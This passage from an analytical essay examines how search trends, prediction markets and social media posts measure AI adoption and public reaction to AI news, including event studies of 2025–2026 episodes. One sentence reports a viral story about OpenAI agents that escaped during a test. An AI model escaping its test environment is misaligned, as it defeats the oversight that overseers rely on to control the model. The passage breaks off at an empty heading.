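They then requested the terms in each cluster from Google together. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" scored zero in 96, 63 and 86 percent of weeks. Requesting all three together reduced the share of weeks with zeros to 40 percent. Adding up the three separate files would have reduced it only to 60 percent, because Google had already replaced small counts with zeros in each file.

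They then smoothed the noisier series by fitting a curve to a moving window of past weeks only. Many smoothing methods also use later weeks, which makes a forecast look better than it could have been at the time. Finally, they removed long-term trends.

They tested the result by forecasting hospitalizations one week ahead from October 2022 to April 2024. The table gives the mean squared error divided by that of a forecast based only on past hospitalizations, so a number below 1 means the search data improved the forecast.

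| Search data in the forecast | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Grouping accounted for most of the national improvement. Raw searches helped in only four locations, while the fully cleaned data helped in 88 percent of states. One likely reason is that each forecast could use up to 35 search series but was fitted to only 104 weeks of data, so a model could easily fit noise rather than a real pattern.

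The 58 percent improvement overstates the practical gain for someone using the forecasts because it is based on squared errors, which give large misses extra weight. Measured in numbers of patients, by taking the square root, the typical national error fell by about 35 percent and the typical state error by about 13 percent.

The national result is also uncertain. The difference between the forecasts with and without searches was not significant in a test of the average error (p = 0.37), but it was modestly significant in a Diebold-Mariano test, which is designed for comparing two forecasts (p = 0.044). Both tests used 80 weeks that covered only two flu seasons, so a few weeks of large errors around a peak could have had a large effect. The evidence from the states is stronger, although their results are not fully independent because flu often rises in many states at once.

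The method may have benefited slightly from hindsight in the choice of searches. Djorno and colleagues found many of them through Google's list of related queries for the whole period since 2004, which seems to include the seasons they used for the test. Someone choosing searches in October 2022 might have had a slightly different list.

Removing the long-term trend would not suit forecasts of AI adoption, because most forecasters want to know that trend. Grouping rare phrases seems more useful.

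### What searches would have to add for AI

The flu studies suggest a general test for any proxy, which is whether it improves on a forecast that uses only the target's own past. In its simplest form, the analyst compares two models:

without searches: y_t = a + b × y_(t−1)

with searches: y_t = a + b × y_(t−1) + c × x_t

Here y_t is AI use in period t, y_(t−1) is AI use in the period before and x_t is the search score. The analyst estimates a, b and c from earlier periods, makes forecasts for later ones and compares the errors:

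gain = 1 − (mean squared error with searches / mean squared error without)

A proxy can match past AI adoption perfectly and still predict it poorly. Suppose a survey puts adoption at 40, 42, 44 and 46 percent in four quarters, while a search index goes from 50 to 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is 1. In the fifth quarter the index stays at 80, either because new users have started to go straight to the app or because adoption has stalled. A forecast based on the index would be 46 percent, while extending the survey's trend would give 48. The search data make the forecast worse if adoption reaches 48 percent, but provide a useful early warning if it stays at 46. One quarter can't show which outcome is more typical, so testing the proxy's predictions requires many quarters.

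*Coupled-NeuralHP* includes a test of this kind, but with searches as the target. It compares several methods for predicting the researchers' search index in each month of 2023.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The index's own past only | 0.320 |
| Own past, AI patents and time of year | 0.295 |
| The paper's new model | 0.295 |

The best methods reduced the error by 0.025, or 8 percent. Measured as squared error, as in the flu study, the reduction was about 15 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the new model's improvement ran from −0.022 to 0.064, so the model may have been no better than extrapolating from the index's own past values. Twelve months of data are too few to detect a gain this small. The new model also performed only as well as a simpler one that used much the same information.

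Even a clear gain would have shown only that patents help to forecast searches. The reverse test in the same paper is more relevant to what searches can forecast. Adding the search index to a simple model of AI patent publications raised the model's typical error by 27 percent, from 532 to 673. Adding it to the researchers' own model raised the error by about 4 percent. This isn't surprising, because patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so this month's searches can hardly affect this month's publications. AI use responds much faster, so searches might forecast it better.

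The test is fair only if it uses data the forecaster could have had at the time. The researchers calculated the weights in their index from earlier months only, but they downloaded each series for the whole period from 2014 to 2023. If searches for "generative AI" peaked in 2023, scaling and rounding would have turned most of the earlier values into zeros and ones. A forecaster who downloaded the data at the end of 2022 would have seen more detail. Analysts can avoid this by downloading the data again for each forecast date and requesting nothing after that date.

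None of the AI studies above tests whether adding search data improves a forecast based on past AI use. The main obstacle is too little data. By May 2026, the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming had produced only about eight quarterly results on AI. Changes to the wording of the Census Bureau's survey left less than a year of comparable results before October 2026.

Search data may fill a longer gap for AI use than for flu hospitalizations. Hospital figures arrive only a week late, so searches give forecasters a short head start. A quarterly survey of AI use leaves a gap of months, in which searches could pick up a sudden change, such as the arrival of a popular new chatbot. Once the survey has about 20 results, a reasonable first test would be whether search data reduce the error in predicting the most recent ones.

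### Questions that Google's numbers settle

The weak link between searches and AI use doesn't matter when a forecasting question is about the search data. The main risk then is that the question's wording doesn't match how Google calculates its numbers. Suppose forecasters are asked in October whether American interest in "AI agent" will be above 50 in the last week of December, and the latest score is 45. In November a scandal pushes searches to 250 on October's scale, so Google makes that week the new 100. Interest in late December is 60 on October's scale, a third higher than in October, but the question resolves as no because the score on the new scale is 24.

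A question about the ratio between two dates' scores avoids this problem. October's score also shrinks, from 45 to 18, so December's is still a third higher. The Metaculus question about searches for Donald Trump used such a ratio. Both scores have to come from the same download, and the question should specify the search term or topic, the country and the full range of dates.

Averaging several downloads helps most when the result is close to the threshold. If the true score is 52 and a single download is typically off by 3 points, about a quarter of downloads will fall below a threshold of 50. Averaging seven independent downloads reduces that chance to about 4 percent. The deadline should also fall at the end of a week, so the last weekly score is complete.

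Traders have bet far more money on Google's annual Year in Search lists than on questions about individual scores. On the prediction market Polymarket, they bet on who would be the "#1 Searched Person on Google" in 2025. Accrue's *#1 Searched Person on Google this year?* puts the total volume at $57.1 million. Under the rules, the winner would be whoever came first in Google's global list of trending people. But the lists rank searches by growth, and Google's *How to understand 2025's Year in Search* says it would be inaccurate to call them the "most searched".

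The invented figures below show how much the difference can matter.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician | 50 million | 62 million | 12 million | 24% |
| A singer | 0.5 million | 10 million | 9.5 million | 1,900% |

The politician had six times as many searches as the singer in 2025, but the singer's searches grew much faster. Google's description doesn't fully define "fastest". The phrase "highest increase in traffic" could mean the largest increase in the number of searches, and the politician would win by that measure. Most traders probably had to guess the exact formula.

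The winner was the singer d4vd, ahead of the rapper Kendrick Lamar. The Sherwood News headline, *Singer d4vd has been named top trending person on Google in 2025*, used Google's wording instead of the market's. *Polymarket Users Suspect Insider Trading After Google Trend Markets Crown Surprise Winner*, from Squiffs, reports that the market put d4vd's chance at 0.2 percent as late as 29 November. Google's comparison covered searches only up to 25 November, so the data that decided the result were already complete. Anyone with access to them could have known the winner while the public still thought d4vd had almost no chance.

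One account made $1.15 million betting on the year's searches in prediction markets. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that American authorities arrested a Google security engineer in May 2026 and accused him of using inside information to bet on what people were searching for. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026) says that prosecutors tied the bets, including those on d4vd and Lamar, to unpublished data for the annual search lists. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

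Whatever the court decides, any question about unpublished search data gives Google's employees an advantage. A question writer can reduce that advantage by using figures the public can look up at any time, such as those on Google Trends, and by closing the question before the period it covers ends.

Struct's *Will the GPT 5 launch be the 1 searched news on Google* lists a Polymarket question about whether the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 would top Google's 2025 news list. It attracted only 92 traders and about $6,000. Under the rules, any topic "reasonably closely related" to the launch counted, including a broader one that contained it. If Google had put "artificial intelligence" first, the market could have resolved as yes even if most of those searches had nothing to do with GPT-5.

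Google's Trending Now page, which lists currently surging searches, is especially awkward for settling questions. *GoogleTrendArchive* notes that Google keeps the lists for only seven days and that the typical surge lasts just 3.3 hours. The page also reports volume in broad ranges such as "100K+" and "200K+", so a listing of "100K+" doesn't show whether a search passed 150,000. The archive keeps the lists for longer, but it is missing about 14 days in total, mostly in September 2025. If a question depends on Trending Now, someone therefore needs to save the page before the deadline passes.

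## Event studies of public reaction to AI news

An event study estimates the effect of an event by comparing what happened afterwards with what would probably have happened without it. Journalists make the same comparison informally when they write that a resignation or a new model caused a surge in searches. For most AI news, any estimate of what would have happened otherwise is little better than a guess, because big stories arrive close together and reach every country at once.

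### How the estimate works

The analyst chooses the date of the event and a window around it, such as two weeks on either side. They then estimate the expected path, which is the level of searches there would have been without the event, and subtract it from the actual level:

effect at t = y_t − ŷ_t

Here y_t is the actual score in period t and ŷ_t is the expected score. The simplest estimate of the expected score is the average before the event. A better estimate uses scores from a place where the event didn't happen. The table gives invented scores for "AI safety" in a country that has just banned a chatbot and in a neighbour that hasn't.

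| | Two weeks before | Two weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 40 | 55 | up 38% |
| Neighbour | 30 | 36 | up 20% |

If searches in the first country had grown by the same percentage as in the neighboring country, its score would have reached 48. The estimated effect of the ban is therefore 7 points, not 15. The analyst has to compare percentages because Google scales each country's scores to that country's own peak.

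An event study's estimate is right only if nothing else affected searches during the window, people didn't expect the event, and Google kept counting searches in the same way. People often do expect AI news, since word of new models tends to leak. If leaks raise searches from 40 to 50 in the week before a release and the release takes them to 60, an analyst who uses that week as the baseline will find an effect of 10 points instead of 20.

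The expected path is rarely flat either. Ben-Zion and colleagues found that searches for ChatGPT follow the school year, so news in early September coincides with students returning to class, and news in June with their leaving.

Suppose searches for a chatbot rise from 60 in late August to 75 in mid-September, after a scandal at the company. If they rose from 50 to 60 in the same weeks of the previous year, the start of term alone would have raised them by the same 20% this year, to about 72. The scandal therefore added about 3 points, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give an estimate of 15.

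### The jump of June 2025

Google Trends scores for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for 58 days, then fell back to their earlier trend of steady growth on 2 August.

One suggested cause was a European Commission consultation on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, since people invited to respond might have looked the subject up. But the consultation opened on 6 June, a day after the jump. Time zones don't explain the difference, because charts covering long periods use UTC, which is only two hours behind Brussels in summer. The consultation was also due to last six weeks, so it would have ended about two weeks before the drop. It was aimed at selected stakeholders, who were probably too few to cause the jump.

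This explanation also shows why it is risky to start with a jump in the data and then look for a cause. Something happens in AI almost every day, so there will be an event within a day or two of any jump.

The shape of the rise is stronger evidence of its cause than the date is. Interest in a news story usually peaks and then fades. A rise that starts in a day, holds for eight weeks and ends overnight looks more like the result of someone switching something on and later switching it off.

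That same summer, an investor reported odd rises in searches for clothing terms unrelated to AI, and suspected that AI tools were sending automatic queries to Google. If searches for AI terms rose for the same reason, public concern about AI can't explain the rise. But the investor had bet against Google's shares and stood to gain if others doubted the company's search figures. Odd rises are also easy to find when there are many thousands of terms to check.

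A made-up phrase appeared in Google Trends, which seemed to support the suspicion because people would have had no reason to search for it. Its appearance could also have come from the random noise that Google adds to its data.

### Could AI tools inflate Google Trends?

AI tools generate automatic queries. When someone asks AI Mode a question, Google's system splits it into subtopics and runs many searches at once, a technique called query fan-out. Assertive Media, a marketing agency, cites research that found an average of 9 to 11 such searches per prompt and a maximum of 28.

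If Google Trends counted even a small number of these automatic queries, they could distort the score for a rare phrase. If people search for "AI risk" 10 times in every million searches and software adds 10 more, the score doubles. The same 10 would add only 1 percent to a term with 1,000 matches per million. Automatic queries could also lower the scores of other terms by increasing the total number of searches. If they raised that total by 10 percent, the score for any term they never contained would fall by about 9 percent.

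Nobody regularly searches for more than 95 percent of fan-out queries, according to Assertive Media. These queries could still add to the score of a shorter term they contain, unless Google first drops them for being rare.

Google says that Trends filters out internal searches made by AI Mode and AI Overviews but can still include other irregular activity, such as automated searches and attempts to spam its results. Google may leave these in on purpose, because removing them would show the people responsible that it had caught them. The company concludes that Trends is "not a perfect mirror of search activity".

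This statement doesn't establish what happened in June 2025. The filter covers only Google's own products, and it may not have existed that summer, since Google's help page listed it only later.

Other companies' tools may have been searching Google at the time. In *Confirmed*, the search consultant Aleyda Solis describes a test, carried out by late July 2025, of ChatGPT with a new web page that neither Google nor Bing had indexed. Gemini could read the page immediately, but ChatGPT could not answer until the page was in a search index. Its answer then drew on the snippet in Google's results. The test suggests that ChatGPT got information from Google, perhaps through another company that collects search results.

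Later that year, ChatGPT users' prompts appeared in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches led to their pages. According to TechSpot, OpenAI blamed a routing glitch that briefly affected a small number of searches, but it did not say whether ChatGPT collects Google's results. Slashdot's *Did ChatGPT Conversations Leak... Into Google Search Console Results?* dates the leak to roughly the two months before November 2025. So Google recorded some of ChatGPT's automatic queries as searches, at least in Search Console. But this happened after the AI-risk jump had ended, and Google may filter Trends data differently.

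Assertive Media suspects that automated queries explain a later rise in searches for "seo", short for search engine optimization. Worldwide interest had changed slowly for 20 years before it rose sharply to a record in 2025 and 2026. The suspicion is reasonable because marketers run many automated tests with that word, but the agency could not separate people's searches from automated ones. It acknowledges that Google's filter may work and that the rise may have another cause.

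The remaining possible explanation for the AI-risk jump is a fault in Google Trends. *Correcting the Signal*, by TickerTrends, a company that sells search data, describes an unnatural spike across many keywords, which the company removed with its own correction. It is unclear whether the AI-risk jump was part of the same problem. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Trends Stalled With Four Hour Filter* (2025) describes a fault on 12 August, but that fault hid recent trends from a list and came ten days after the AI scores had returned to normal.

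| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest | Searches were already growing | Sudden start and end, and no event that fits both dates |
| Automatic queries | Sudden start and end; ChatGPT seems to have used Google's results that summer | No proof that such queries reached Google Trends |
| Measurement fault | Sudden start and end; unrelated terms reportedly rose too | No known fault with matching dates |

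A technical cause seems more likely than a two-month burst of concern about AI. It is harder to tell which of the two technical causes is right, because an AI tool that stopped searching on 1 August would produce the same chart as a fault that Google fixed that day. AI Mode alone is a poor explanation because its use kept growing after August, unless Google started to filter its queries then.

No one has proved that automatic queries affected Google Trends, or that the clothing and AI terms rose for the same reason. Google could settle both questions from its records. Until then, analysts should leave these 58 days out of any baseline for the two terms. Otherwise, comparing July with August 2025 would seem to show a collapse in concern about AI that probably never happened.

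### September 2026

Event studies of September 2026 are difficult because too much happened at once. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Within days, a colleague put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and news organizations around the world reported it.

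AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) asked on 11 September whether AI could kill us all, and Hindustan Times published *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) the next day. By 14 September the coverage itself was drawing criticism, and Bode (2026) complained in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* about the press's obsession with the subject. On 16 September, Charles (2026) reported another resignation with a similar warning in *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job*.

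| Week | Events |
|---|---|
| 6–12 September | Coxon resigns; his colleague's estimate spreads; press coverage grows |
| 13–19 September | Reports of a resignation at Google DeepMind; a poll on fear of AI |
| 20–26 September | President Trump says official documents will call AI "super intelligence" |

A weekly chart combines Coxon's resignation, his colleague's estimate and the first wave of coverage into a single score, so an analyst cannot separate their effects without further assumptions.

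Daily scores are of limited help in separating the effects of two events close together, because nobody knows how quickly interest in the first would have faded. The table uses invented figures to show searches rising after a resignation on Tuesday and a second event on Thursday. All figures are points above the level before the resignation.

| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
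| Actual rise | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| If interest in the resignation halves daily | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Left for the second event | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| If interest in the resignation settles at 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Left for the second event | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Both accounts fit the data perfectly, yet the second event matters more than twice as much in one as in the other.

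The events also influenced each other. Most people heard about Coxon's resignation from the press, so the effect of his resignation partly overlaps with the effect of press coverage. His resignation may also have made editors more interested in the one at Google DeepMind. Comparison countries don't help much with these stories, since the BBC, the Guardian and AFP all covered them. Such comparisons were more useful for Trump's new name for AI, which the rest of the world largely ignored.

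AI was also in the news before 8 September. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, recalls a viral story from a few weeks earlier about OpenAI agents that had escaped during a test. If that story was still raising searches in early September, a baseline from those weeks would be too high. If interest in it was fading, searches would have fallen without the resignation, and a baseline that assumes constant searches would understate the resignation's effect.

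Polls from the same weeks have a similar problem. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll on 18 September, ten days after the resignation. But SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 percent of Americans already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. A majority in September 2026 is therefore not evidence that the month's news changed many minds.

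An analyst could still estimate the combined effect of the whole month, but would need a long window. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, was writing about parents' reactions as late as 28 September. Searches for "Jacob Coxon" would give a cleaner measure of attention to him, because few people had reason to look him up before he resigned. They wouldn't show how many people became interested in AI risk because of him.

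### Testing milestones against ordinary months

A placebo test checks an apparent effect by running the same analysis on dates when nothing special happened. If those dates produce effects just as large, the result for the real date means little. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das ran this test for four AI milestones in 2022: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. They used the other eight months of the year as placebos.

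For each month, the researchers took the 12 months before it and the 12 months starting with it. They fitted their model of AI patents and searches once to the whole 24 months and once to each half. If the month marked a break, two models should fit the data better than one. They combined the improvements in fit for patents and searches into a single score. A negative score means that splitting the data made the fit worse.

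| Month | Milestone | Gain for patents | Gain for searches | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None | −39.88 | 0.039 | −2.232 |
| February | None | 10.29 | −0.044 | 0.358 |
| April | DALL-E 2 | 4.51 | −0.023 | 0.130 |
| August | Stable Diffusion | −94.65 | 0.003 | −3.130 |
| October | AI Bill of Rights | −47.71 | 0.028 | −1.656 |
| November | ChatGPT | −99.10 | 0.014 | −3.711 |

February, a placebo month, had the highest score, and the month of the ChatGPT milestone ranked 11th out of 12. Milestone months averaged −2.09 and placebo months −2.26, which is nearly the same. Rafe and Das conclude that no milestone produced a robust break, and they call the analysis exploratory.

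November's low score comes from the patents, and ChatGPT could hardly have affected patent publications so soon, so the score does not show that the public barely noticed it. On searches alone, November ranks fifth. Searches gained most in January 2022, when Google changed how it collects the data. The differences are too small to show that the change caused January to rank first, but the timing is a reason to distrust the ranking.

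ChatGPT's release could also affect every placebo's score, because a window of 12 months on either side of any month in 2022 includes it. Eight placebos are too few to test one milestone. Even if ChatGPT's month had beaten all eight, the chance of that happening by luck would have been one in nine, or 11 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent limit. The data are monthly and cover only the United States, so a reaction that lasted a few days or took place elsewhere would be hard to see.

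### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a much better test. The country's data protection authority announced it on Friday 31 March, and it took effect the next day. Because the ban was sudden, applied to one country and ended in late April, researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours and with itself before, during and after the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected daily data on searches about VPNs in 25 European Union countries. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italians could use a VPN to reach it as if they were abroad. The researchers identified patterns shared by the other countries' searches and measured how closely Italian searches had followed each one in the three weeks before the ban. They used those patterns to estimate what Italian searches would have been without the ban.

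On Monday 3 April, Italian searches were 52.2 points above the estimate. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week. These are points on Google's scaled index, not percentage points of all searches, as the paper calls them. A 52-point gap is large on that scale, but the index doesn't measure how many people searched.

People who search for a VPN may not go on to use one, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, free software that hides a user's location. The number of Italians who connected through Tor's "bridges", unlisted entry points that are hard to block, was about 10 percent higher than expected that week, while the number who used its ordinary entry points hardly changed. This is consistent with people trying to avoid a block, since websites can more easily recognize and refuse the ordinary connections.

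*Beyond Code* (2025) also shows that Italian searches for "VPN" rose during the ban and returned to earlier levels once it ended. The return makes it much less likely that another event in the same week caused the rise, because that event would also have had to fade when the ban ended.

Kreitmeir and Raschky left out weekends, so they missed the first two days of the ban, when many people may have looked for a way around it. The ban also affected only one country, so they can't show that people elsewhere would react the same way. They call the evidence on circumvention tentative in a later version of the paper, but it is much stronger than any evidence about the effects of a single story in September 2026.

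The same project shows how fragile event studies can be. Its first version emphasized a different result, that the ban cut Italian software developers' output by about half for two working days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) did not retain that result.

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 8,000 | More than 36,000 |
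| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Main measure of output | Releasing a version of a program | Several kinds of coding activity |
| Result | Down about 50% for two working days | No clear change overall; less experienced developers about 10% more likely to be active for two working days |

Both versions studied the same ban and used the same control-country design. The 50 percent fall was the only statistically significant result of eight, which covered four measures of output in two groups of developers. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about a third of the time.

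In the first version, Kreitmeir and Raschky ran a placebo test and found no change in activities that ChatGPT shouldn't affect, such as adding a member to a project. This made a general disruption in Italy a less likely explanation, but it couldn't rule out a chance result in the measure they were studying.

### Safeguards

Placebo terms would catch many changes in measurement. For "AI safety", an analyst could check "food safety" and "road safety", which have nothing to do with AI but would probably move if Google changed its sample. The analyst should choose the placebo terms before looking at the data and pick ones about as popular as the main term, because rarer terms are noisier. The clothing terms from summer 2025 resemble a placebo test, but they are weak evidence because somebody picked them after noticing that they had risen.

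Placebo dates show how large an effect can arise by chance. Meeting the usual 5 percent standard takes at least 19 of them, and with 19, the effect at the real date has to be larger than the effect at every placebo date. The dates should be far enough apart that their windows don't overlap, and no placebo window should contain the event. With windows of two weeks on either side, 19 placebos need about a year and a half of data, so the method works better for short reactions to news than for lasting changes.

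When an event is local, such as a ban, a state law or a product launch in one country, unaffected regions are the best guide to what would have happened without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis of the coding results in the 2024 version, leaving out one comparison country at a time, and got similar estimates. An analyst of search data can do the same to check that one unusual region isn't producing the result. When the news is global, no region is unaffected, and the analyst has to rely on placebo terms and past seasons instead.

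Fixing the window in advance prevents the analyst from trying several and keeping the most impressive result. Someone who tests 20 independent windows in which nothing happened has a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent significance level. Before an announced event, such as a vote on an AI law, forecasters can write down the search term, country, dates and method for estimating the expected path. For a surprise like Coxon's resignation, they can use rules they set for earlier events.

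A second data source guards against faults in the first if the two don't share errors. Tor's user counts served this purpose in Italy because they don't depend on Google. For the jump of June 2025, an analyst could check daily views of Wikipedia's articles on AI safety, after removing bots as far as possible. If those views stayed level on 5 June and 2 August, a surge of human interest would be even less plausible.

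## Whether online behaviour shows approval or fear

Counts of searches and page views show how much attention AI gets, but not whether people welcome or fear it. Social media posts express opinions, but only those of the people who post, and the software used to score their sentiment often gets it wrong. Polls are still the best evidence of how people feel about AI, although most pollsters ask too rarely to catch a brief reaction.

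### Why a search has no direction

A search for "AI jobs" may come from a clerk afraid of losing work, a student choosing a degree or a journalist researching a story. Google warns that Trends is "not a scientific poll" and that a spike shows only that many people seem to be searching for a subject "for some unspecified reason".

Searches can rise even when worry doesn't. If worried workers make 40 of every 100 searches for "AI jobs", and the other 60 double because universities start to advertise AI degrees, the total rises by 60 percent while the workers' searches stay at 40.

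A real change in worry might also barely show. Suppose 52 percent of people are worried about AI, and they search for "will AI take my job" twice as often as everyone else. If the worried share grew to 62 percent, which would be a very large shift in opinion, searches for the phrase would rise by only about 7 percent:

(2 × 0.62 + 0.38) / (2 × 0.52 + 0.48) ≈ 1.07

One popular news story could easily move searches by more than that.

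Wikipedia page views also don't show whether readers approve of AI or fear it, since they only count how often an article, such as the one on AI safety, is opened. No published study seems to have compared page views of AI articles with polls on AI, so there is no evidence yet that these page views track concern.

Comparing search data with a poll can show approval or fear only if the poll asks about feelings. The Pew question used to check the index in *Coupled-NeuralHP* was about attention, so even a perfect match would have shown nothing about approval or fear.

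### Searches that sound worried

Some search phrases seem to express a feeling, and companies have used them to measure anxiety. *AI anxiety surges among Americans in 2025* reports that Cybernews and nexos.ai analysed Google Trends data and concluded that Americans worried more about losing control of AI than about losing their jobs. The companies counted phrases such as "is ai legal" and "is ai private" as signs of worry. But a shop owner who wants to sell posters made with AI might search "is ai legal" without being worried about AI.

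The résumé-writing service Zety analysed eight searches to measure what it calls "AIxiety" in each American state. Four are about job loss, such as "AI layoffs", and four are about training, such as "AI course". A state that scored 80 on the job-loss searches and 20 on the training searches would have the same average, 50, as a state with the opposite scores, where people were mostly keen to learn.

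The search "Will AI take my job" is a better candidate for a measure of fear, and Vendo Digital treats it as a sign of British fears about employment in a sponsored article. But people who ask are presumably unsure of the answer. Someone already certain that AI will replace them has less reason to ask, so searches could fall as people become more pessimistic.

National University's *AI, Skill Gaps, and the Fear of Being Left Behind* reports that after ChatGPT's release, searches about AI, skills, degrees and the job market began to rise at the same times. The university links this pattern to anxiety about careers, but ambition would also produce it, and so would a weak job market that coincided with growing interest in AI.

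These are all companies' or universities' own analyses, and there seems to be no academic study that validates such phrases for AI. Such a study could compare searches with survey results. YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026. If searches for "will AI take my job" doubled over those months, a change in that belief probably wasn't the cause.

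### What software makes of social media posts

Posts contain more information than searches because people often say what they think in them. To analyse thousands of posts, researchers use software to label each one, then check a sample of the labels against human judgements.

Software that classifies posts needs a clear target. Tone is whether the words are pleasant or angry, while stance is whether the writer is for or against something. "I'm furious that they took my favourite model away" has a negative tone, but its writer likes the model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new models, measures the writer's stance towards the AI system. The study tested its classifier on 150 hand-labelled posts. With a sample that size, a classifier that got 80 percent right could have a true accuracy about 6 points higher or lower.

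*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies, examined 230,576 posts made in 39 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2025. Trust was slightly more common than distrust. Most judgements of both kinds were about whether the product worked well, and a complaint that GPT-4 had stopped following instructions counted as distrust. A person can make that complaint because they rely on GPT-4 every day, so this kind of distrust is very different from fear of AI.

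The researchers paid people to label 2,690 posts, with five labels for each. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They dropped 17 percent of the posts, including any on which fewer than three people agreed. The best software scored about 0.8 out of 1 on F1, a measure that is lowered by both false alarms and missed cases. That test used only posts clear enough for a majority to agree on, so accuracy across all 230,576 posts was probably lower.

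Its score was only 0.24 for posts that expressed both trust and distrust, some of them ironic. Mixed feelings about AI are common. In a YouGov (2026) poll that let people choose several words for how they felt about advances in AI, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". Software that handles ambivalence badly may therefore misclassify many people's views.

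Better software can't fully solve this problem if people disagree about what a post means. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), the kappa between two human coders was only 0.42, and between a language model and the coders it ranged from 0.48 to 0.61. The researchers reasonably concluded that the model was no less reliable than another person, but its labels for the 3,789 posts still contain a lot of error.

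Errors can also hide a change in opinion. Suppose software assigns one in five negative posts to the positive group and one in five positive posts to the negative group. The measured negative share is then:

measured share = 0.8 × true share + 0.2 × (1 − true share)

If the true share rises from 40 to 60 percent, the measured share rises only from 44 to 56. More sarcasm after a disappointing release could increase the error rate and distort the result further.

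Some software makes less damaging mistakes. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) used software to score 17,012 reviews of AI apps and checked 279 of the scores against human labels. The software was right 75.3 percent of the time, and most errors involved neutral reviews rather than confusion between praise and complaint. About nine in ten of the reviews it labelled negative were negative. Reviews may be easier to score than forum posts because their purpose is to judge a product.

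### Who posts, and who gets noticed

Average sentiment can change because different people join the conversation. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users in the two months after ChatGPT's release. People in technical occupations tended to post earlier and more favourably, while those whose work centred on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The conversation grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

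The next table uses invented figures to show how this works.

| | Early week | Later week |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' posts | 80 | 80 |
| Positive share among programmers | 70% | 70% |
| Writers' posts | 20 | 120 |
| Positive share among writers | 30% | 30% |
| Positive share of all posts | 62% | 46% |

Support appears to fall by 16 points although neither group has changed its view. Following the same users over time would reveal this, but a chart of average sentiment doesn't.

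Twitter posts also gave a misleading picture of American opinion in the months after ChatGPT's release. Rauchfleisch and colleagues cite several studies that found mostly positive or neutral posts about ChatGPT, and one that found negative posts becoming less common. Yet the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent the following summer, according to Pew Research Center (2026). People can like a new chatbot and still worry about AI in general, which may explain part of the difference.

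Upvotes and comments can make one side seem larger than its share of posts. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) classified 798 Reddit posts about data centers and found 31 percent against them, 12 percent in favour and 57 percent with no stance. Opposing posts drew far more upvotes and comments, averaging about 180 comments each. The researchers took this as a sign of mobilization among opponents, since users did not disproportionately downvote posts in favour. Comment counts alone don't show how many commenters agreed with the post.

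Automated accounts add further noise. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users' responses to AI legal advice, used a language model to sort 5,341 reactions and classified 132 as coming from bots and 24 as spam, about 3 percent in total. That may be an undercount, because a model can easily mistake a fluent AI-written comment from an ordinary-looking account for a person's. The study also counted stances with keyword lists, which handle sarcasm poorly. A list of supportive words that includes "thanks" will count "thanks for nothing" as support.

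Changes to the platforms make comparisons over several years harder. Twitter ended free data access for most researchers in 2023 and became X that July. Comparing tweets from early 2023 with posts on X in 2026 would mix changes in opinion with changes in who uses the site and which posts researchers can collect.

### What polls show

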